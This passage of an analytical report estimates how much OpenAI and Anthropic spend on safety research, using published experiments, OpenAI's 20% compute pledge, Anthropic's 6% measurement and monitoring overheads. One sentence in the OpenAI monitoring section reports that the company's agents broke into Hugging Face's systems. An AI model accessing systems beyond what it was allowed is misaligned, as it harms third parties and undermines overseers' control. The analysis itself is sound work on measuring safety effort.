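Safety's resources would be as useful as 7.9% of the lab's people and 7.9% of its research compute, more than safety's 5.7% share of spending. If safety research depended more on people than Greenblatt's equation assumes, the result would be closer to the 10% headcount share. But the equation describes progress in AI software, and there is no evidence here that it fits safety research. Its "labour" also includes the work of AI agents, which a headcount leaves out.

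This is a good argument for using headcount to measure research effort, but not for using it to measure spending. Olson wrote that the real measure of a company's commitment is "where they put their money", but she counted staff. Her figures are evidence that safety teams were small in March 2026, but they can't show that safety received 3.4% of the four labs' spending.

Glass.ai's count, like others based on online profiles, would show a trend better than a size if the firm repeated it with the same definition. The comparison should use shares rather than headcounts, because Anthropic would have needed about 200 safety staff by the end of September just to match its 3.8% share in March.

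## Estimating safety compute from published experiments, pledges and disclosed shares

Outsiders can't tell how much compute safety staff use by counting them, so an estimate of safety compute needs other evidence. A few safety papers give enough detail about an experiment to estimate its cost. In 2023, OpenAI promised part of its compute to safety, and Anthropic measured safety's share of its research compute for one week in July 2026. The results differ enormously, mainly because they cover different kinds of work and are measured against different totals.

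### Pricing published experiments

An experiment's cost is easiest to estimate when the lab states it. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents worked for just over 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22 per agent-hour. They closed 97% of a performance gap on the task, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

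At $430,000 a year each, the cash cost used earlier for Anthropic's staff, the two researchers cost about $16,500 for their week, almost as much as the agents' $18,000. That comparison leaves out any time people spent setting up the agents and checking their work. If the $18,000 reflects the prices customers pay for Claude, the agents may have cost Anthropic only about $2,700 to run, because serving costs were about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

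Most papers give no cost, but some state how much computing they took. Gemma Scope is a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a model's internal activity into patterns that people can study. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) reported in *Gemma Scope* that the project took more than 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3, which was about 3.14 × 10²³ operations:

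0.20 × 3.14 × 10²³ = 6.3 × 10²²

This is a tenth of BLOOM's operation count. BLOOM's rental cost was $1.99 million, so at the same cost per operation the computing would have cost about $200,000. Newer chips or Google's own TPUs would have made it cheaper.

An estimate based only on the number of operations also leaves out storage, which can be a large cost. DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of data on the models' internal activity. At a typical cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing it for one month would cost about $450,000, more than twice the estimate for computing. Google owns its storage and presumably pays much less.

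For a third experiment, an outsider has to guess a missing number. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens. The size of the autoencoder also depends on GPT-4's width, the number of values the model passes from one layer to the next, which OpenAI keeps secret. GPT-3's width was 12,288. If GPT-4's is the same, the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens gives:

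6 × (2 × 16 million × 12,288) × 40 billion = 9.4 × 10²²

The factor of 2 accounts for the autoencoder's two halves, one that finds the features and one that rebuilds the original activity from them. At BLOOM's price per operation, the training would have cost about $300,000, or twice that if GPT-4 is twice as wide as GPT-3. The researchers also used methods that skip much of this arithmetic, which would lower the cost, but they had to run GPT-4 to produce the data, which would raise it.

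### Why the sum is a minimum

Together the three experiments cost about half a million dollars, but they come from three different labs, so the sum isn't an estimate for any one of them. Anthropic would have to run about 3,300 experiments the size of its agent demonstration in six months to use 1% of its research compute. A hundred autoencoders at $300,000 each would cost $30 million, or 0.6% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

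Such sums almost certainly underestimate safety's real share. Labs don't publish all their safety research, and papers usually leave out the failed runs that came before the successful ones. Studies of a lab's newest models seldom state the models' size, so an outsider can't price the experiments that probably cost the most, and the sum omits them.

Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, but there is no evidence that published experiments take a similar share of safety compute, so there is no basis for multiplying their compute by ten to estimate the total. A lab has to release models if it wants customers, but it can publish nearly all of its safety work or hardly any of it.

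When a model's size is an outsider's guess, as with GPT-4, even the minimum is uncertain because the guess may be too high. Only the $18,000 figure comes directly from a lab.

### Two readings of OpenAI's 20% pledge

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to aligning AI systems much smarter than people.

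Read literally, the pledge covers a fixed amount, a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI didn't say how much that was. A low guess counts only the hardware that trained GPT-4, which cost about $800 million to buy. A fifth of that is $160 million, assuming the chips are used for the four years they might last. A high guess starts from the $13 billion that Microsoft had promised OpenAI by then. A fifth of that is $2.6 billion, which is on the high side because OpenAI had already spent part of the money and had other things to pay for besides compute.

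Many people instead understood the pledge as 20% of the company's compute for as long as the work lasted. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and it committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Those three years total $73.1 billion, excluding the half-years at either end of the four-year period.

| Reading | Total compute, $bn | 20% of it, $bn |
|---|---|---|
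| Fixed amount, low guess: GPT-4's hardware | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Fixed amount, high guess: Microsoft's promised money | 13 | 2.6 |
| A share of all compute, 2024 to 2026 only | 73.1 | 14.6 |

The second reading requires at least 5.6 times as much compute as the most generous version of the first, and about 90 times as much as the least generous.

A fixed amount also becomes a smaller share of compute spending as a company grows. Spread evenly over four years, $2.6 billion is $650 million a year. That would have been 9.6% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, 4.0% in 2025 and 1.3% in 2026. OpenAI could therefore keep the literal promise in 2026 with about 1% of its compute, while many readers would assume it was using 20%.

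### Whether OpenAI kept the promise

*Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had never given the Superalignment team the promised compute. These people said the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's budget never came close to 20%. *TechCrunch* had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI often refused the team even a fraction of what it had promised. The two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. But Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which makes the reports more credible.

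OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months into the four years. If the allocation had been spread evenly, the team would have been due a fifth of it by then, or between $33 million and $540 million on the literal reading. The press reports are good evidence that the team received less than its members thought OpenAI had promised, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the literal promise, because it could still have used the rest of the fixed amount by July 2027. However, OpenAI had closed the team it set up to do the work, which weakens that defence.

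Sam Altman replied that Leike was right, and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour the pledge. Altman wrote in August that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

That wording changed both parts of the fraction. The total was no longer clearly limited to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which made the promise larger. But it was also easier to keep, because "safety efforts" could include monitoring, safeguards and security as well as research on superintelligent systems. Neither version shows what OpenAI actually spent, so an outsider can't use 20% as safety's share in a budget for OpenAI.

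### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's figure is better evidence, because the company measured work that had already happened and gave the dates. It found that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety from 13 to 20 July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations as safety, which is close to this report's narrow definition.

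To compare the 6% with OpenAI's pledge, an outsider has to convert it to a share of all compute. Research took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, but perhaps no more than 49% in the third quarter:

0.06 × 0.66 = 4.0%

0.06 × 0.49 = 2.9%

So safety research took roughly 3% to 4% of Anthropic's compute that week, at most about a fifth of what OpenAI's pledge would require on the second reading. Anthropic never made such a pledge, and OpenAI's later wording also covers work not counted in the 6%.

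A single week may not be typical. If a lab pauses a training run that was using 40% of its research compute and leaves those chips idle, safety's share of the chips in use rises from 6% to 10% (6 ÷ 60), even though safety researchers are using the same amount of compute as before. Anthropic expects its measurements to change if the labs agree to slow down.

Safety's share of research compute can fall when a large training run starts. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research may need less compute than training frontier models does. Even if a lab expanded its safety research every month, that share would fall whenever its training runs grew faster.

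No outsider has checked the 6% so far. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data so that they can monitor this and similar measurements. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". That is a fair description of total compute, which leaves evidence in contracts, power bills and satellite images. Safety's share is harder to verify, because a chip draws power whether it is testing a model for dangerous abilities or training it for commercial tasks. To check that share, evaluators would need Anthropic's records of what each job was for.

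### What the 12% refers to

Anthropic published a second percentage, 12%, which reporters described in three ways. Ghaffary wrote that between 6% and 12% of computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported that research driven by AI made up 12% of all research compute, which would mean that the 12% was not a share for safety. Soni wrote that safety used 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out.

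Soni's version is almost certainly right. Infobae and a Hebrew article in Globes, *אנתרופיק מציגה*, describe the 12% the same way. All three outlets were reporting on the same Anthropic post, so they don't confirm the number independently, but they are unlikely to have all misread the sentence in the same way. Ghaffary's range also makes sense only if both numbers are shares for safety. Infobae lists the safety work as research and testing, which is further evidence that "monitoring" was the wrong word.

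In the "6 to 12%" range, the 6% is for all research compute, and the 12% is for only the part used for AI-led research. The range therefore isn't a margin of error, and its midpoint of 9% doesn't describe anything.

Together the two numbers limit how much of Anthropic's research compute AI-led work can have used. If d is that fraction, then:

safety's share of the remaining research = (6% − 12% × d) ÷ (1 − d)

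If AI-led work used a quarter of research compute, safety's share of the rest was 4%. If it used half, safety's share of the rest was zero, because AI-led projects would account for all the safety compute. So AI-led work's share of research compute, d, can't have been much above 50%, allowing for rounding.

The gap between 6% and 12% could mean that Anthropic's staff give their agents a lot of safety work, or that the agents are better suited to it. Anthropic could also be counting large training runs as led by people, which would make the total used to calculate the 6% much larger without affecting the 12%. In that case, the higher share for AI-led work wouldn't mean that Claude favours safety research, or that automating a lab would double safety's share.

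### Work that serves both aims

The classification rule affects the 6% figure more than any of these reporting errors do. Soni reported that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it classifies work as capability work when it serves safety and capabilities equally.

Dean and Larsen propose a stricter rule that counts compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities. The next table applies both rules to an invented lab. Anthropic has a rule for work that helps safety and capabilities equally, and we infer from it how Anthropic would treat work that mainly helps safety but also helps capabilities somewhat.

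| Effect of the work | Share of research compute | Anthropic's rule | Dean and Larsen's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only safety | 3% | Safety | Non-capabilities |
| Helps mainly safety | 3% | Probably safety | Capabilities |
| Helps both equally | 10% | Capability | Capabilities |
| Helps mainly or only capability | 84% | Capability | Capabilities |

Anthropic's rule gives a safety share of 6%, and Dean and Larsen's gives 3%. Splitting the equal work between the two aims would give 11%, and counting all of it as safety would give 16%. Anthropic's figure is therefore conservative compared with a rule that credits safety with some of the equal work, but not compared with Dean and Larsen's.

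The right rule for counting shared work depends on what the estimate is for. An estimate of how much safety research a lab does should give shared work some credit, because its results help make models safer. If the aim is to estimate how much a lab spends on safety at the expense of its products, shared work should be left out, because the lab would have paid for most of it anyway. This report used the second test at the start to decide what counts as safety spending, and that test supports Anthropic's rule or a stricter one.

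Dean and Larsen's categories would also make labs easier to compare, because they separate research from serving customers, internal use of models, and monitoring. Companies' public reports would then show safeguard classifiers separately from research, so a reader could calculate both a narrow and a broad safety share from the same document. However, "non-capabilities" research is an imperfect measure of safety research, since it may include other work that doesn't make models more capable.

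Another category is idle compute, which includes spare machines, broken machines and new chips not yet in use. A lab pays for idle chips, so they belong in a budget. If Anthropic measured its 6% against chips in use, and a tenth of its research chips were idle, safety's share of what it paid for would be 5.4%.

Dean and Larsen expect a 6% error after extra auditing. If that means six percentage points of research compute, a reported safety share of 6% could mean a true share anywhere from zero to 12%. The range would narrow to between 5.6% and 6.4% if the error were relative to each reported share.

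### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20% figure, unrelated to its 2023 pledge. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), and OpenAI said it would not pass that cost on to customers.

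An overhead is an addition to a cost, not a share of it. If a job costs $100, monitoring it costs another $20, so monitoring is 16.7% of the total. Its share of all OpenAI's compute then depends on how much work the system covers. If c is the covered fraction before monitoring:

monitoring's share = 0.2 × c ÷ (1 + 0.2 × c)

| Fraction of other compute covered | Monitoring's share of all compute |
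|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

OpenAI hasn't disclosed the covered fraction, so its monitoring could take anywhere from a small part of Anthropic's 6% to well over twice that. The monitoring would count as safety spending only under the broad definition, unless OpenAI was also using the system to study better ways of monitoring.

Anthropic found a similar overhead when it tested a system that screens conversations for help with weapons. The system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). As with OpenAI's system, that percentage applies only to the conversations the system screens.

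The 6% probably leaves out Anthropic's screening of its own research agents. Suppose the screening adds 20% to the compute used for AI-led research, as OpenAI's system does for the work it covers, and AI-led research uses a quarter of Anthropic's research compute. The screening would then use the equivalent of 5% of research compute (0.20 × 0.25), nearly as much as all the safety research in the 6%. Both inputs are guesses, but they show that a broad estimate of safety compute could be almost double a narrow one, even without safeguards for customers.

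## A worked estimate of safety spending and its margin of error

The first half of 2026 is the best period for estimating Anthropic's safety spending, because its accounts limit how much of the compute bill could have gone to anything but research. On the narrow definition, the estimate starts from at least $5.93 billion of research compute and the 6% that Anthropic measured in July. In billions of dollars:

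safety compute = 5.93 × 0.06 = 0.36

Anthropic's operating expenses were $16.98 billion, based on the revenue and operating loss in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). Safety compute's share of all spending was therefore:

0.36 ÷ 16.98 = 2.1%

Even here, the choice of total slightly changes safety's share. Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* (2026) reported an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion, which excludes stock-based compensation and donations. That implies costs of $14.7 billion, of which safety compute would be 2.4%.

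### A range for safety compute

If free access to Claude had cost nothing, instead of the $0.64 billion that Tom's Hardware subtracted, research compute would have been $6.57 billion.

Safety's share is much less certain, partly because the sample week came after the half-year had ended. The middle of the half-year was 1 April, about three and a half months before the sample week. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026), so it would have grown by half in that time:

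4^(3.5 ÷ 12) = 1.5

If research compute grew at the same rate while safety researchers used a constant amount, safety's share would have been 9% in April. It could also have been lower than 6%, for example if the sample week included an unusual number of safety tests. A lower limit of 3% allows for a week with twice the normal share. The range is then:

low: 5.93 × 0.03 = 0.18

high: 6.57 × 0.09 = 0.59

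That is 1.0% to 3.5% of operating expenses.

The 6% and the $5.93 billion may also cover different work. If a fifth of the $5.93 billion was internal use of Claude that Anthropic doesn't count as AI research, the 6% applies to $4.74 billion, and safety compute was $0.28 billion.

If Anthropic measured the 6% in chip-hours, the share of cost could also differ from 6%, because chips vary in price. If safety researchers used chips costing 20% more than average, 6% of the hours would be about 7% of the cost.

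### Adding staff

Anthropic's recorded staff bill for the half-year was about $2.9 billion, made up of $2.2 billion of stock-based compensation and an estimated $0.7 billion of cash pay. Safety staff made up about 3.8% of employees in March, according to Glass.ai's count. If they cost as much as the average employee:

safety staff = 2.9 × 0.038 = 0.11

safety spending = 0.36 + 0.11 = 0.47

That is 2.7% of operating expenses. The calculation assumes that the people Glass.ai overcounted by defining safety broadly offset the people it missed. If safety's share of staff is between 2% and 8%, safety spending is between $0.06 billion and $0.23 billion.

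The estimate can be checked against Anthropic's research and development spending, which R&D World put at $9.74 billion for the half-year. Subtracting research compute leaves at most $3.8 billion for researchers' pay, data and everything else in that total. Even if all $3.8 billion went on pay and safety staff received 8% of it, they would have cost $0.30 billion, not far above the top of the range.

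The recorded bill excludes $2.9 billion of stock units that were pending the listing. If employees had earned all of them in the half-year, safety staff would have cost $0.22 billion instead of $0.11 billion. But total expenses would have risen too, so safety's share of spending would have been 2.9%, almost unchanged.

### The same steps for OpenAI

For OpenAI, 2025 is the best year to use because its audited accounts, which show costs of $34 billion, leaked. Capefearadvisors found that OpenAI paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Half would be $17 billion, near the $16.3 billion reported in the press for its cloud spending. The match is only approximate, because OpenAI also bought compute from other companies and may have paid Microsoft for other things.

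About half of the $16.3 billion went to research. But OpenAI has published no figure for safety's share, so the only measured number available is Anthropic's:

16.3 × 0.50 × 0.06 = 0.49

Estimating OpenAI's staff costs also requires guesswork. The table assumes an average of 3,500 employees in 2025 at $1.5 million each, including stock. The figure for safety's share of staff is from March 2026, after the year had ended.

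| Amounts in $ billion | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Type of input | OpenAI, 2025 | Type of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 8.95 | Reported, in a filing | 16.3 | Reported, by the press |
| Research's share | 66% | Modelled | 50% | Modelled |
| Safety's share of research compute | 6% | Reported, for one later week | 6% | Assumed |
| **Safety compute** | **0.36** | | **0.49** | |
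| Staff costs | 2.9 | Shares reported, cash modelled | 5.25 | Assumed |
| Safety's share of staff | 3.8% | Modelled from public profiles | 4.4% | Modelled from public profiles |
| **Safety staff** | **0.11** | | **0.23** | |
| **Safety spending** | **0.47** | | **0.72** | |
| Operating expenses | 17.0 | Reported, in a filing | 34 | Reported, from leaked accounts |
| **Safety's share of spending** | **2.7%** | | **2.1%** | |

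Both columns use Anthropic's 6%, so the table would miss any real difference in how the two labs divide their research compute. The last row therefore doesn't show that Anthropic spends a larger share of its budget on safety than OpenAI does. Business Today reported that labs have no standard method for such measurements, so even a published figure from OpenAI might not be comparable with Anthropic's.

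### How the errors combine

The safety compute estimate multiplies three inputs, so it helps to express each error as a factor. An input with an error factor of 2 could be half or twice the true value. Doubling an estimate changes it by more dollars than halving it does, but the two changes are the same size on a logarithmic scale.

If the errors are independent, they combine on that scale by adding the squares and taking the square root:

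combined factor = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²))

Reasonable factors for a lab with leaked accounts might be 1.2 for total compute, 1.3 for the research split and 2 for safety's share:

exp(√(0.182² + 0.262² + 0.693²)) = exp(0.763) = 2.1

The formula gives a smaller result than 3.1, the product of the three factors, because independent errors often partly cancel. Multiplying the factors would be right only if all three errors were as large as possible and went in the same direction. All three factors must describe the same level of confidence, such as a 90% range, and the result then describes that level too.

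Squaring the errors makes the largest one dominate. Even with perfect knowledge of total compute and the research split, the combined error factor would only fall from 2.1 to 2, so months of work on chip counts and contracts would hardly improve the safety estimate.

The range of 3% to 9% used for Anthropic isn't symmetrical on this scale, because it allows for a factor of 2 below the estimate but only 1.5 above. A factor of 2 in both directions would give 3% to 12% and raise the top of the range for safety compute to at least $0.71 billion.

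For OpenAI, a factor of 2 for safety's share is too small because the 6% comes from a different company. A factor of 3 gives a range of 2% to 18%. The low end allows for reports that OpenAI turned down its safety team's requests for chips, and the high end is close to the 20% that many people thought it had promised. The combined factor is 3.1, which puts OpenAI's safety compute in 2025 between $0.16 billion and $1.5 billion.

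Compute and staff costs are added together, not multiplied, so their errors combine in dollars. For Anthropic, the low values are $0.18 billion and $0.05 billion below the central estimates, and the high values are $0.23 billion and $0.12 billion above them:

below: √(0.18² + 0.05²) = 0.19

above: √(0.23² + 0.12²) = 0.26

Anthropic's safety spending was therefore about $0.28 billion to $0.73 billion, or 1.7% to 4.3% of operating expenses. Adding the two low values together and the two high values together would give a wider range, $0.24 billion to $0.82 billion.

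The same method, with a factor of about 2.2 for staff, puts OpenAI's safety spending at roughly $0.4 billion to $1.8 billion, or 1% to 5% of its costs.

### When the inputs share a source

The formula fails if an error in one input also affects another. For example, the low estimate of OpenAI's research compute in 2025 is $7.5 billion, which is total compute ($16.3 billion) minus the cost of serving customers ($8.8 billion). If the true total were 20% higher, research compute would be $10.8 billion, more than 40% higher. Research's share of compute would also rise, from 46% to 55%, so underestimating the total would also mean underestimating the share.

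If the errors in those two inputs always moved together, their factors would multiply to 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56, and combining that with the third factor would give 2.3 instead of 2.1. If all three errors moved together, the combined factor would be 3.1.

Leaks create the same problem. Epoch AI based its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending on reporting by *The Information*. A mistake in that reporting could affect the spending total, the compute bill and the research split at once.

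Shared sources can also make a single number look better supported than it is, as with the press reports of Anthropic's 6%. Averaging three independent measurements, each with an error factor of 2, would reduce the factor to about 1.5, but averaging three reports of the same measurement would leave it at 2.

Such links are easy to miss when a secondary source sounds confident. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, Dwarkesh (2026) wrote that about a quarter of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending went to inference, and that the share was "certainly closer to 50% if not higher now". The first number comes from Epoch, so it doesn't confirm Epoch's estimate. The second appears to be his own guess, and OpenAI's forecast of $32 billion for training in 2026 suggests a lower share for inference.

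### Definitions aren't errors

All these ranges describe uncertainty about one quantity, safety spending on the narrow definition. The broad definition describes a different quantity. For Anthropic's first half of 2026, a rough broad estimate adds three items to the $0.47 billion:

- $0.30 billion for screening AI agents, if this used the equivalent of 5% of research compute
- $0.15 billion for safeguards on customers' use, if these took 5% of serving costs, including free access
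- $0.11 billion for staff, if the broad definition covers twice as many people

The total is about $1.0 billion, or 6% of operating expenses. All three additions are assumptions, so this figure is much less reliable than the narrow one. The two estimates would differ even with perfect data.

Averaging 2.7% and 6% gives 4.4%, which isn't the right answer under either definition. Someone who wants to cover both should give two estimates, each with its own range.

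The rule for work that helps both safety and capabilities causes a similar problem. Suppose safety's share in a single week is typically within a factor of 1.5 of its long-run average. If the weeks vary independently, averaging all 26 weeks of a half-year would reduce that factor to 1.08. But if Anthropic used the same rule for shared work every week, the average would still depend on that rule.

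### Which inputs are worth improving

The next table changes one input at a time in the narrow estimate for Anthropic, whose central value is $0.47 billion.

| Input | Values tried | Safety spending, $bn | Width, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of research compute | 3% to 9% | 0.29–0.64 | 0.36 |
| Safety's share of staff | 2% to 8% | 0.41–0.59 | 0.17 |
| Research compute | $4.74bn to $6.57bn | 0.39–0.50 | 0.11 |
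| Cost of a safety employee compared with the average | 0.75 to 1.5 times | 0.44–0.52 | 0.08 |
| Average cash pay | $250,000 to $600,000 a year | 0.46–0.48 | 0.02 |

Total compute isn't in the table because Anthropic published it.

Safety's share of research compute matters most, and only the lab can measure it. Anthropic has said it will publish its measurements regularly, and a few more weeks of data would show whether July was typical. Job records like those Dean and Larsen propose would help more, because they would also list the chip type, so an outsider could check both the share and the prices behind it.

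The second input is easier for outsiders to improve. A lab could publish the number of people on its safety teams without revealing anything about its chips, and a researcher could check the number against public profiles.

A disclosure like Anthropic's would improve the estimate for OpenAI the most. One measured week would reduce the combined factor for its safety compute from 3.1 to about 2.1. If the central estimate stayed the same, the range would shrink from $0.16–1.5 billion to $0.23–1.0 billion. Exact figures for OpenAI's total compute and research split, without a safety share, would reduce the factor only to 3.

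Pay data would help least, because better salary figures for Anthropic would change the estimate by only about $20 million. They may still be useful for other parts of a budget.

### Checking someone else's estimate

A reader can judge most published estimates of safety spending with six questions:

1. What work counts as safety, and did the estimator decide before calculating the share?
2. What is the percentage a share of? Applying Ghaffary's range of 6% to 12% to the whole compute bill for the half-year, for example, would give $0.54 billion to $1.07 billion, compared with $0.36 billion here.
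3. Do all the inputs cover the same company and period?
4. Which inputs are reported, which are modelled and which are assumed?
5. Do several of the sources go back to one document?
6. Is the final range at least as wide as the range for the weakest input? If the estimate multiplies its inputs and treats their errors as independent, a narrower range is a mistake.

For example, EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* lists "Safety & Alignment" at 5% to 8% of Anthropic's costs, or $400 million to $700 million a year. The table probably counts safety researchers' pay twice, because its separate talent row covers about 2,500 employees, roughly the whole company at the start of 2026. The safety row also includes Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles and falls largely outside both definitions.

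If $400 million to $700 million is 5% to 8% of total costs, those costs are $8 billion to $9 billion a year, but Anthropic's operating expenses were $12.65 billion in 2025. That spending is 3.2% to 5.5% of the 2025 figure. The 5% to 8% range also allows for an error of only a factor of about 1.3 either side of its middle, which is hard to justify without the lab's own compute records. The same page puts competitors at 1% to 3%, but this report's estimates for OpenAI are too uncertain to support that comparison.
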